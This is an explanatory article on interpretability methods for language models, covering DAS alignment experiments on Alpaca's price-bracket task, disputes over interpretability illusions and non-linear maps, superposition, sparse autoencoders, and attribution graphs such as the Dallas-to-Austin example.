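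The boundary is blurred so that gradient descent can adjust it. If it were sharp from the start, shifting it slightly would usually change nothing, and training would give no indication of which way to move it. Lowering β during training gradually turns the partial swaps into complete ones, and for the final evaluation every entry in the mask is exactly 0 or 1.

With one source, the activation vector after a swap is

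h_new = R⁻¹[(1 − M_j) ∘ R h_base + M_j ∘ R h_source]

where h_base and h_source are the vectors from the two runs, R⁻¹ undoes the rotation and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. Training looks for the rotation and boundaries that minimise

Σ over pairs (b, s) of CE(N(b, s), A(b, s))

Here b is a base and s is a source. N(b, s) is the set of probabilities that the network gives to possible answers after the swap, and A(b, s) is the algorithm's answer after the same swap. CE is cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the algorithm's answer.

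As published, this objective does not reward keeping the subspace small. *Boundless DAS* (Wu, 2023), a tutorial that repeats part of the Alpaca study, adds a penalty that grows with the subspace's width. Such a penalty would help explain why the learned subspaces shrink during training.

In Alpaca, the activation at one token position in one layer has 4,096 dimensions, so R has about 16.8 million entries. Wu and colleagues trained each alignment on 20,000 examples, which took about an hour and a half on a single GPU.

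### A question about prices

Wu and colleagues instructed Alpaca to answer yes if an amount lies between two bounds, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and no if it doesn't. The bounds vary between prompts and are followed by the amount to check, such as 9.50 dollars. Amounts range from 0.00 to 9.99 dollars. The bounds are always between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars apart, because Alpaca made more mistakes when the gap was smaller or larger.

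Wu and colleagues used a simple task because they had trouble finding a harder one that needed an intermediate step and that an open model of the time could solve. They tried mathematics, logic, general questions and code on several models, mostly without success, but Alpaca answered 85% of the price questions correctly.

Wu and colleagues considered four algorithms:

- **Lower bound only.** Check whether the amount is above the lower bound and store the result. A later step deals with the upper bound and gives the answer.
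- **Both bounds.** Store two results, whether the amount is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound. Answer yes if both are true.
- **Mid-point distance.** Find the middle of the bracket. Answer yes if the amount is no further from it than half the bracket's width.
- **Bracket identity.** Store the whole bracket as one variable, then check whether the amount falls inside it.

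All four answer every price question correctly, so Alpaca's ordinary answers cannot show which of them it uses. Swaps can. Take these two inputs:

| | Bracket | Amount | Above the lower bound? | Below the upper bound? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.30 to 8.55 | 9.50 | yes | no | No |
| Source | 2.00 to 6.00 | 3.00 | yes | yes | Yes |

Under the both-bounds algorithm, copying "below the upper bound" from the source into the base makes both checks true, so the answer should change from No to Yes. Copying "above the lower bound" should change nothing, because it is true in both inputs. Under bracket identity, the swap gives the base the source's bracket, 2.00 to 6.00. The base's amount, 9.50, is outside that bracket too, so the answer should stay No. It should also stay No under mid-point distance, because the new middle, 4.00, is 5.50 away from the amount, which is more than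 half the base's width (3.625).

A change to Yes would still be weak evidence by itself, because the source's answer is Yes and directions that carried the finished answer would produce the same change. Other pairs remove this ambiguity. Wu and colleagues describe one in which the base has the bracket 2.50 to 7.50 and the amount 1.50, and the source has the bracket 3.50 to 8.50 and the amount 9.50. The correct answer to both is No, but the source's amount is above its lower bound and the base's amount is below its upper bound. Swapping in the source's result for the lower bound should therefore produce Yes, which is not the correct answer to either input.

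### The scores for the four algorithms

Wu and colleagues ran a separate search at each token position from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt, in seven of Alpaca's 32 layers. They ran every search three times from different random starting points and kept the best result. As a baseline, they replaced the learned rotation with a random one.

| Algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
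|---|---|---|
| Lower bound only | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both bounds | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The last two algorithms have higher baselines because their swaps change the answer less evenly, so a method that ignores the variable is right more often. The two boundary-check algorithms score 0.36 to 0.40 above their baselines, while the last two score only 0.10 to 0.12 above theirs.

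The lower-bound algorithm's score of 0.90 is higher than Alpaca's accuracy on the task. Wu and colleagues explain that a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state than its own computation had. The score also doesn't make this algorithm a better account than the one with both bounds, which includes the lower-bound claim and requires finding two variables at once, a harder task than finding one.

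When Wu repeated the search for the lower-bound variable in the tutorial, IIA reached 0.96 on a version of the task where the model's accuracy was 0.92. The ranking of the four algorithms is therefore fairly convincing. It is less clear what the boundary variables consist of, because the Alpaca study did not include a further search like the one that divided BERT's variable into two words. The directions for "above the lower bound" could contain the result of the comparison, or they could contain the amount and the bound before the model has compared them.

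### Where the variables appear

Both boundary variables were easiest to find in layer 10 at position 75 of the prompt's 82 tokens, just after the amount, and in later layers at the last token. IIA fell sharply at the four positions after 75. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca finishes the boundary checks shortly after processing the amount and later copies the results to the last token, where it produces an answer. Mid-point distance and bracket identity had moderate scores at every position.

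A variable can be present in more than one place, so a researcher can set two copies of it to different values. In *An Exploration on Voting Mechanisms*, Wu, Du and Pimentel (2023) did this with the lower-bound variable in layer 15, at positions 75 and 80, near the end of the prompt. When the two copies disagreed, the model tended to follow the earlier one. That would make sense if later layers were still reading from position 75, but the researchers caution that more tests are needed to know whether the preference holds generally.

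In the successful searches, each variable needed only 5 to 10% of the 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400. IIA stayed level while the subspace shrank to this size. In unsuccessful searches, the width went to zero. A variable with two values could in principle fit in a single direction, so a subspace of a few hundred dimensions may well contain other information too. The share can be much smaller elsewhere. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports using Boundless DAS to search Pythia models for what distinguishes low-frequency from high-frequency inputs. The learned subspace took up 5.7% of the dimensions in the 70-million-parameter model and 0.6% in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, with an IIA of 100% in both.

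### New brackets, odd prefixes, and True or False

A rotation with 16.8 million adjustable numbers could fit quirks of the training prompts, so Wu and colleagues kept the learned alignments fixed and tested them on a different kind of prompt.

In one test, the researchers trained the search for the lower-bound variable on a single price bracket, 5.49 to 8.49, and applied the result to the bracket 2.51 to 5.51. If the directions carry a yes-or-no result, the particular prices shouldn't matter. In another test, they put irrelevant sentences written by GPT-4 before the instruction, such as "Pigeons love rooftop cinema nights." They also changed the required answers from yes and no to True and False.

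| Test | Alpaca's accuracy | Best IIA | Correlation with the original pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket used in training | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| New bracket | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| True and False | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The last column compares IIA across positions and layers with the pattern in the main experiment. For True and False, leaving out the last token in the top three layers raises the correlation to 0.92. This suggests that Alpaca turns the result of the checks into particular words only near the end.

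The True and False test is the most informative of the three because it uses different answer words. A search on yes-or-no prompts can succeed by finding directions that only push the model towards one of those two words, and these directions would not work with other answers. All three tests ask one kind of question in nearly the same wording, so they show that the variables are stable within the price task, but not whether Alpaca uses them for other comparisons.

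### The questions Alpaca gets wrong

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the same variables are present when Alpaca answers wrongly. On questions it answers correctly, the best IIA for the both-bounds algorithm was 0.88. On 1,000 questions it answers wrongly, IIA was 0.71, and the pattern across positions and layers correlated at 0.84 with the original pattern. They suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism in both cases and narrowly misses the right answer when it fails.

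They stress that 0.71 is far above Alpaca's accuracy on these questions, which is zero by construction. But zero is a misleading baseline because there are only two answers. A swap that merely disturbs a wrong answer will often turn it into the right one, and for many swaps the right answer is also what the algorithm predicts. The similar pattern across positions and layers is better evidence for a shared mechanism.

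### A random rotation and an untrained model

The search might find something like a variable in any large network, even if training had not put it there. Two controls address this possibility.

In the first control, Wu and colleagues kept the learned boundaries and replaced the learned rotation with a random one. At position 75 in layer 10, IIA for the both-bounds algorithm fell from 0.83 to 0.53, so the result depends on which directions are swapped, not just how many. But this control cannot rule out overfitting, because the random rotation was never trained.

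In the harder control, Wu and colleagues ran the full search on a model with Alpaca's architecture and random weights, which gets almost none of the price questions right. This model should contain no boundary checks, yet IIA in its first layer reached 69% at some positions, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer. The search had found directions that pushed the model towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them. Wu and colleagues could also find directions that pushed it towards "dog" and "give".

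The IIA of this accidental alignment dropped to 0% on all the transfer tests and in a second untrained model with different random weights. Alpaca's alignments lost almost nothing on the transfer tests, which makes those tests more important evidence than the high scores in the main experiment. The two weaker algorithms' scores of 0.70 and 0.72 are hardly better than the 69% that a search achieved in a network that had learned nothing. This comparison is rough, because the most common answer may not be equally common in the two experiments.

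Geiger and colleagues had seen an early sign of this problem. DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small random networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Wu and colleagues expect accidental structure to be more common in very large models.

Neither control addresses the possibility that swaps create activations Alpaca would never produce on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found this divergence when they repeated the price experiment, and reduced it by adding a small training term, without lowering IIA.

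### What a failed search leaves open

Wu and colleagues say that if IIA reached 100%, they could claim to have found a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. But a low IIA does not prove that the network lacks the structure being tested. Researchers can only test the algorithms they think of, and a rotation can only find variables that lie along straight directions, so it could miss one that the network stores in a highly non-linear way.

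The search also covers only one token position at a time. Ten positions together would have 40,960 dimensions and need a rotation matrix with 1.6 billion entries, too many for the GPUs that Wu and colleagues had. The search could therefore miss a variable spread over several tokens. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) later trained a second network to choose the token positions automatically in Llama3-8B.

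Even the right algorithm need not reach an IIA of 100% on Alpaca, because all four candidates answer every question correctly and Alpaca doesn't. A perfect score would take an algorithm that also predicts the mistakes. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, came closer to this with a related task on seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models. They asked which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. With r for the number and s for the size of the unit, the first quantity is larger if

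(log r₁ + log s₁) − (log r₂ + log s₂) > 0

This grouping corresponds to converting both quantities to a common unit and then comparing them. The same sum can also be grouped as

(log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂) > 0

which corresponds to comparing the numbers, comparing the units and adding the results. The two procedures always agree, but they have different intermediate variables. In Qwen3-4B, DAS gave a higher IIA for the second grouping in every layer that Sasaki and colleagues report, and the other models behaved similarly. The first grouping also scored above the chance level of 0.5, so the models may represent the converted quantities to some extent.

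The models seem to make these comparisons crudely. When two lengths were close, Sasaki and colleagues could explain 76% of the variation in Qwen3-4B's preference from which number was larger and which unit was larger. The exact difference between the lengths explained 2%. This accounts for many of the errors, since in close cases the larger number has the smaller unit. Alpaca's boundary checks could be similarly approximate, and the four error-free candidates could not have revealed it.

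An intermediate score such as 0.72 is also hard to interpret because it could come from an algorithm that is roughly right on all inputs or from one that is exactly right on some of them. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by testing swaps between individual pairs of inputs, then looking for groups in which nearly every swap works in both directions. They tried this on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to compute "(A and B) or C". A search for the final answer in layer 7 gave an IIA of about 0.78. The failures were systematic. One group consisted mostly of inputs where "A and B" was false, so the answer was C, and swaps within that group nearly always worked. The algorithm was missing the variable "A and B". When they added it and searched again, they found it with almost perfect accuracy.

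*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a related remedy, also tested on GPT-2 small, in which the proposed algorithm changes with the input. For some inputs, the algorithm may have no intermediate variables. This makes the combined account more accurate but doesn't explain how the network handles those inputs, so researchers also have to report how many there are.

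## Does a successful alignment show that the model runs the algorithm?

In Alpaca, swapping values between inputs along the directions learned for a boundary check produced the answer that the algorithm predicted up to 90% of the time. This suggests that Alpaca computes the check and uses the result, but doesn't prove it. A swap can also succeed because it triggers a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use, or because the alignment map does part of the computation. Even a sound result may be consistent with other algorithms.

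### A swap along the diagonal

A hypothetical component's activation has two coordinates. It is (−1, 0) on the base input and (1, 0) on the source input. Later parts of the network use only the second coordinate, which is 0 on every input.

Swapping the first coordinate, the second or both leaves the output unchanged. But a search such as DAS can also swap along a diagonal, for instance the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. A swap along one direction works as follows:

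patched = base + (source · v − base · v) v

Here the bracket is √2, so the patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second coordinate is no longer 0, and later parts of the model react to it. The patch therefore influences the output through the second coordinate, although the inputs differ in the first.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion, because the swap makes the component look as if it carries a variable that it normally plays no part in transmitting. They built a network with three hidden units that copies its input x:

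hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third unit copies the input to the output. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping the third unit changes the output to 5. Swapping along the diagonal of the first two units gives hidden values of (3, 2, 1) and also changes the output to 5, so the two swaps are equally good if judged only by their outputs.

### An MLP layer between the heads

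Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pass the position of the repeated name to the name movers in layers 9 and 10. The layer 8 MLP is between them, and the original study found that it contributes little.

This MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on later computation. The researchers used DAS to find one direction for name position in these neurons and another in the residual stream just after the layer. They then swapped the values along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. A fall of 100% in the logit difference means the model no longer prefers either name.

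| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that nothing reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

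Swapping a single direction in the MLP removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name, but swapping the entire layer slightly strengthened it. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect after its unread part was removed. It was also close to the direction that most affects the name movers' attention (cosine similarity 0.78). Makelov and colleagues therefore count it as a success for DAS, and they recommend searching in the residual stream because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position passes through it.

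The MLP result could also mean that the layer holds two codes for name position that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule this out but think it is unlikely. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, and they expect similar directions in any unused MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

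### Is it an illusion?

The five researchers who wrote the Alpaca study and two colleagues disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They say these directions are simply part of how networks represent information. Activations usually vary partly in directions that the rest of the network doesn't read, so even a good direction may lose much of its effect when its unread part is removed. Their example was the third unit of the toy network, which really does the copying but kept only 20% of its effect without its unread part.

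That figure depends on a choice of scale. Removing the unread part shortens the vector, and Wu and colleagues swap along it without restoring its length to 1. They say in a footnote that restoring the length would increase the loss, but it removes the loss, and the output is again 5. The test still fails to catch the false direction. The diagonal also gives 5 with the length restored, and keeps 40% of its effect without that step. This toy network reads its hidden units along only one direction, so the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones. In GPT-2, swapping the whole layer is a clearer check because it doesn't depend on how anyone divides the direction.

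Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction changed only 4% of the answers, which they would call a failed search. When they repeated the experiment, they again got about 4%, compared with 70% in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such a direction still matters, because several components often share a signal and three with this much effect would change the answer. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to encode "give the other answer" and would probably fail on new facts.

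Neither side disputes the geometry, and Wu and colleagues agree that such directions will be common in MLP layers. Atticus Geiger, one of Wu's co-authors, also co-wrote the later published version of the paper they criticised.

The Alpaca result holds up fairly well here. That search ran in the residual stream, its IIA was far above 4%, and the alignments worked on new brackets and new answer words. But searching there doesn't guarantee that the swapped activations are ones the model would normally produce. Grant and colleagues show how easily a swap can create abnormal ones. Suppose the normal activations fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), outside the disc. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but not if it activates a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues could bring Alpaca's swapped activations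 closer to normal without lowering IIA, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on abnormal ones.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, automates a check of this kind. It flags a patched activation that lies far from the normal distribution and treats it as suspect if the patch also has at least a tenth of the original effect. The default threshold is a distance of 2, measured relative to the normal spread. Ordinary activations in a large model would also exceed this threshold unless the distance is adjusted for the number of dimensions.

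### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing every learned direction with a swap of the whole activation vector, which involves no training. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as the whole-vector swap. Researchers had read scores like these as a sign that DAS isolates a variable especially well. But if the vector is split into perpendicular parts, then to a first approximation

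effect of the whole ≈ effect of the learned part + effect of the rest

so a part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B chooses between "terrible" and "great" for a film review. Swapping one learned direction just before the output moved the choice three times as far as swapping the whole vector, so the rest must push back by about twice the whole effect.

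The usual training objective for DAS keeps rewarding larger effects, so it favours such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess effect disappeared across fourteen models. In GPT-2, the MLP direction fails their comparison badly. Even the residual-stream direction that both sides of the earlier dispute accept has a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%), so some of its effect may not reflect how the network normally works.

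The Alpaca search used the same kind of objective, and its IIA for the lower bound exceeded the model's accuracy, so training may have contributed to the score. But the whole-vector swap is not a straightforward reference for Alpaca, because it transfers everything at a token position, while the algorithm's prediction concerns a single boundary check.

### Any network, any algorithm

DAS rotates activations, which is a linear operation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They prove that a perfect alignment then exists between a network and any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

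- **Countable inputs.** It must be possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for strings of text.
- **No lost information.** Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- **Reachable outputs.** In every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- **Enough room.** The network has space for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
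- **Correct answers.** The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Because the inputs are countable, only countably many activation vectors can occur in a layer, while there are uncountably many real numbers. The map can therefore give each vector new coordinates, any one of which is enough to identify the whole vector and the value of every variable up to that layer.

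A swap then mixes coordinates from different inputs into a combination that usually matches no normal activation. The map has to convert this combination back into some activation, but the definition doesn't specify which one. We can tell from the coordinates what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and by the third assumption some unused activation makes the network give that answer, so the map is defined to convert the combination into that activation.

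In the price task, such a map could compute that a swap should produce "yes" and then produce an activation that leads the later layers to output "yes". The score would be 100% even if Alpaca had not compared any prices, because the map itself would implement the algorithm.

The second and third assumptions can fail in real networks, although Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second if one ignores numerical rounding. The theorem also doesn't establish whether anyone can find such a map from a limited number of examples.

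### Perfect scores on models that cannot do the task

To find out, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a more powerful map, a small reversible neural network. They first repeated an experiment in which a three-layer network compares two pairs of objects. With a rotation, IIA for the comparisons fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the variables were easiest to find in earlier layers. With the more powerful map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer singled out the earlier ones. With the most complex maps, IIA also exceeded 80% on networks with random weights. For one algorithm, which stores a copy of the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with every map. Further tests suggested that the map was too small, so a perfect map may exist but be hard to learn.

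The next experiments used the indirect-object task in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one variable was whether the names follow the order "A and B ... A" or "A and B ... B". Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn this task. Yet the non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on models of every size with random weights, and could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models after training. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

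In the largest model, an eight-layer map had a nearly perfect score throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Simpler maps scored well only when the model was better trained. A linear map's score rose roughly with the model's accuracy and approached 100% only at the end of training.

### Linear maps and unfamiliar names

One reply to the last result is to keep the map linear, so that it can't do much computation of its own. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) adopts this restriction for that reason. But the restriction assumes that the network stores the variable in a linear subspace. The months and numbers that lie on circles may still fit this assumption, since a rotation can isolate the plane that contains a circle. Other variables may violate it, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence of non-linear codes in recurrent networks.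 They find linear maps intuitively more convincing but say that they cannot justify this formally. Researchers did not settle a similar dispute about probes, where a complex classifier may learn a property that the network never uses.

A second reply is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear map failed. Ordinary held-out sentences had not exposed the problem, because they reused the same names. Linear maps need this test too, since Makelov and colleagues found that DAS can overfit when the training sentences contain only a few names. However, a failure could also mean that the model uses a different mechanism for the new inputs.

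*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) suggests other partial safeguards: assigning variables to separate groups of components, testing for influences that the map leaves out, and changing several variables at once. Changing several variables at once would not rule out the maps in the theorem, because they give the right answer for any combination of swaps.

The Alpaca study meets both conditions, since its map was a rotation and the alignment transferred to new prompts, whereas the accidental alignment with an untrained model did not. The theorem raises more doubt about the study's negative results. Mid-point distance and bracket identity scored badly with a linear map, but a non-linear map might raise their scores, as it did in the third layer of the comparison network. The ranking shows which variables Alpaca stores in a linearly accessible form, but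 Alpaca may also use other variables.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough that they could list every candidate. They compared the GPT-2 study's strategy, which they call "where-then-what" (first find the circuit, then interpret it), with the Alpaca study's, which they call "what-then-where".

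Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". These methods have different intermediate steps.

For the first strategy, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then assigned a logic gate to each neuron in every way consistent with its activations. This gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. For the second strategy, they tested only two algorithms, matching each algorithm's variables to groups of neurons. They found mappings with an IIA of 100% for both algorithms, 159 in total.

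More neurons made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. These medians exclude networks for which the search found none. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decrease levelled off after four gates. This gives some reason to hope that language models, which use the same parts for many tasks, allow fewer explanations than their size suggests.

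The circuit counts are high partly because the test was lenient. A circuit only had to give the right answers by itself, so half of a redundant mechanism would pass, although it would fail the completeness test that Wang and colleagues applied to GPT-2 small. The 159 alignments are harder to dismiss, because they got perfect scores on the same kind of test that Alpaca's alignment passed. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring simpler explanations did not narrow them down to one.

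They also question whether an explanation must be unique. If researchers only want to predict or control a network, several explanations may serve equally well, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. Uniqueness matters more if the explanations predict different behaviour in new situations. Later evidence is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports structurally different circuits in Pythia models that are functionally interchangeable, whereas the differing circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) are not interchangeable.

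*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) explains why uniqueness is so hard to establish. One example is enough to show that some circuit of a given size is sufficient, but showing that no smaller circuit is sufficient requires ruling out all of them. The Alpaca result is of the first kind. It is good evidence that some directions in the model behave like the boundary checks, but showing that Alpaca uses this algorithm and no other would require testing rival algorithms.

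The study did this for two rival algorithms, using swaps for which the algorithms predicted different answers. Two is a small sample, since even for XOR, Méloux and colleagues list 56 formulas of limited depth, and a model that compares a price with two bounds could use many more.

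## Why did researchers move from attention heads to learned features?

The GPT-2 study began with attention heads, and the Alpaca study began with algorithms that researchers had written down. Since 2023, many researchers have begun with learned features instead. These are directions in a model's activations that a second network is trained to find, without researchers first specifying a task or an algorithm. Researchers then work out what each feature represents.

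A circuit made only of attention heads can leave out components that the task requires. The indirect-object circuit, for example, contains no MLP layers, although GPT-2 small fails at the task without them. Adding whole MLP layers to a circuit helps little, because knowing that a layer matters doesn't show what its thousands of neurons compute. Heads and MLP layers also do many unrelated jobs on ordinary text, which is why *Circuit Tracing* looks for smaller units.

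Single neurons are smaller than attention heads, but many have the same problem. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used a toy network to show how training could produce such neurons.

### Five features in two dimensions

These researchers assume that a network represents each feature of its input, such as a mention of a particular person, as a direction in activation space. A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network could therefore use superposition, which means storing more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them.

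The toy network compresses a list of feature values, x, into a shorter list, h, and then tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i, and b is a learned offset for each output. Each feature is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance I_i:

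L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, the solution depends on the sparsity:

| Sparsity | What the network stores |
|---|---|
| 0% | the two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% | the four most important features, as two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90% | all five features, as the corners of a pentagon |

A network can store two features in one dimension by giving them opposite weights, W = [1, −1]. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, then h = 1 and Wᵀh = (1, −1). ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the network rebuilds (1, 0) exactly. If both features have value 1, they cancel to give h = 0, and the network recovers neither. At 80% sparsity both are active in only 4% of inputs, and at 90% in only 1%, so the benefit of fitting two features into one dimension outweighs the occasional error.

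The trick depends on ReLU. Without it, the loss behaves roughly like

L ~ Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)²

The first sum falls when the network represents a feature, and the second rises whenever two directions overlap, whether positively or negatively. A linear network therefore never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions. With ReLU, negative overlap adds no error as long as only one feature is active. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a fully active feature adds 0.31 to the outputs of its two neighbours. A negative offset removes this extra output, and slightly longer directions restore the active feature's own value.

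Elhage and colleagues also found that a toy network can compute absolute values while its features are in superposition. They suggest that real networks may be noisy imitations of much larger, sparser ones, but they say it is "very unclear" how far their results extend to real networks. Their artificial features were independent of each other, and the researchers knew in advance what they were, which nobody does for a language model.

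### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the list. It takes an activation vector x from the model and expands it into a much longer list of feature values:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

It then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each feature. W_enc, b_pre and b_enc are learned too. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the amount of feature activity, so only a few features are active at a time. This reverses what the toy network did, which was to squeeze many sparse features into a few dimensions.

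Researchers quickly applied the method to large models. Anthropic's interpretability research series, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, lists an autoencoder for a one-layer transformer in October 2023 and one for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in May 2024.

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present at one place in the model, but not how the model computed them. A transcoder comes closer to showing this computation because it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Researchers can replace the MLP layer with the transcoder and trace how one feature contributes to another.

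If each layer has its own transcoder, a signal that persists through the model tends to appear as a separate feature in every layer, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains. Cross-layer transcoders avoid this repetition. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a_k

Here ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of the MLP in layer ℓ, a_k lists the feature activations in layer k, and W_dec^{k→ℓ} converts them into contributions to layer ℓ. *Circuit Tracing* illustrates the benefit with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in layer 1.

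The simpler picture may be less accurate. In the chain, Copenhagen and Denmark features seemed to reinforce each other from layer to layer, and the cross-layer version doesn't show this. Because its features can write directly to distant layers, it might also represent a multi-step computation as a set of shortcuts.

### How to build an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* builds the attribution graph for a prompt as follows:

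1. Run the model on the prompt. Record where each attention head attends and the scaling factors used in normalisation, and hold both fixed from then on.
2. Replace each MLP output with the transcoder's prediction, and add an error term for whatever the prediction missed. The resulting "local replacement model" now matches the original's output on this prompt exactly.
3. Draw a node for every active feature, every input token, every error term and the most likely output tokens.
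4. Calculate the connections. The influence of a source s on a target t is A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}, where a_s is the activation of s and w_{s→t} adds up all the direct linear routes between them. Because everything else is fixed, the total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming connections.
5. Remove the nodes and connections with little influence on the output. By default, this cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about ten and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.
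6. Label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group those that play the same role on this prompt.
7. Test the graph by changing features in the original model.

Step 7 is essential because the exact match in step 2 comes from the error terms and holds only for the unmodified prompt. Step 6 still requires human judgement and a lot of time. After pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so published papers show much simpler diagrams.

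### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". It could have identified Texas first and then its capital, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contains both routes. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then both activate features that promote "Austin". The "Dallas" features also connect directly to "Austin".

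To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed groups of features in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the "say a capital" features but left the Texas features almost unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model no longer answered with a capital.

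In the most informative test, the researchers ran the same question about Oakland to find the features for California, then returned to the Dallas question, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model's answer became "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the state is an intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not explain the new answer. Some swaps to places other than US states also worked but needed stronger changes, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this mechanism.

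Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. To suppress a feature, Lindsey and colleagues set it to a negative multiple of its original value, which it would never reach in normal use. The procedure also holds earlier layers at their altered values, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers. They also chose their labels and groups before seeing the results of the interventions.

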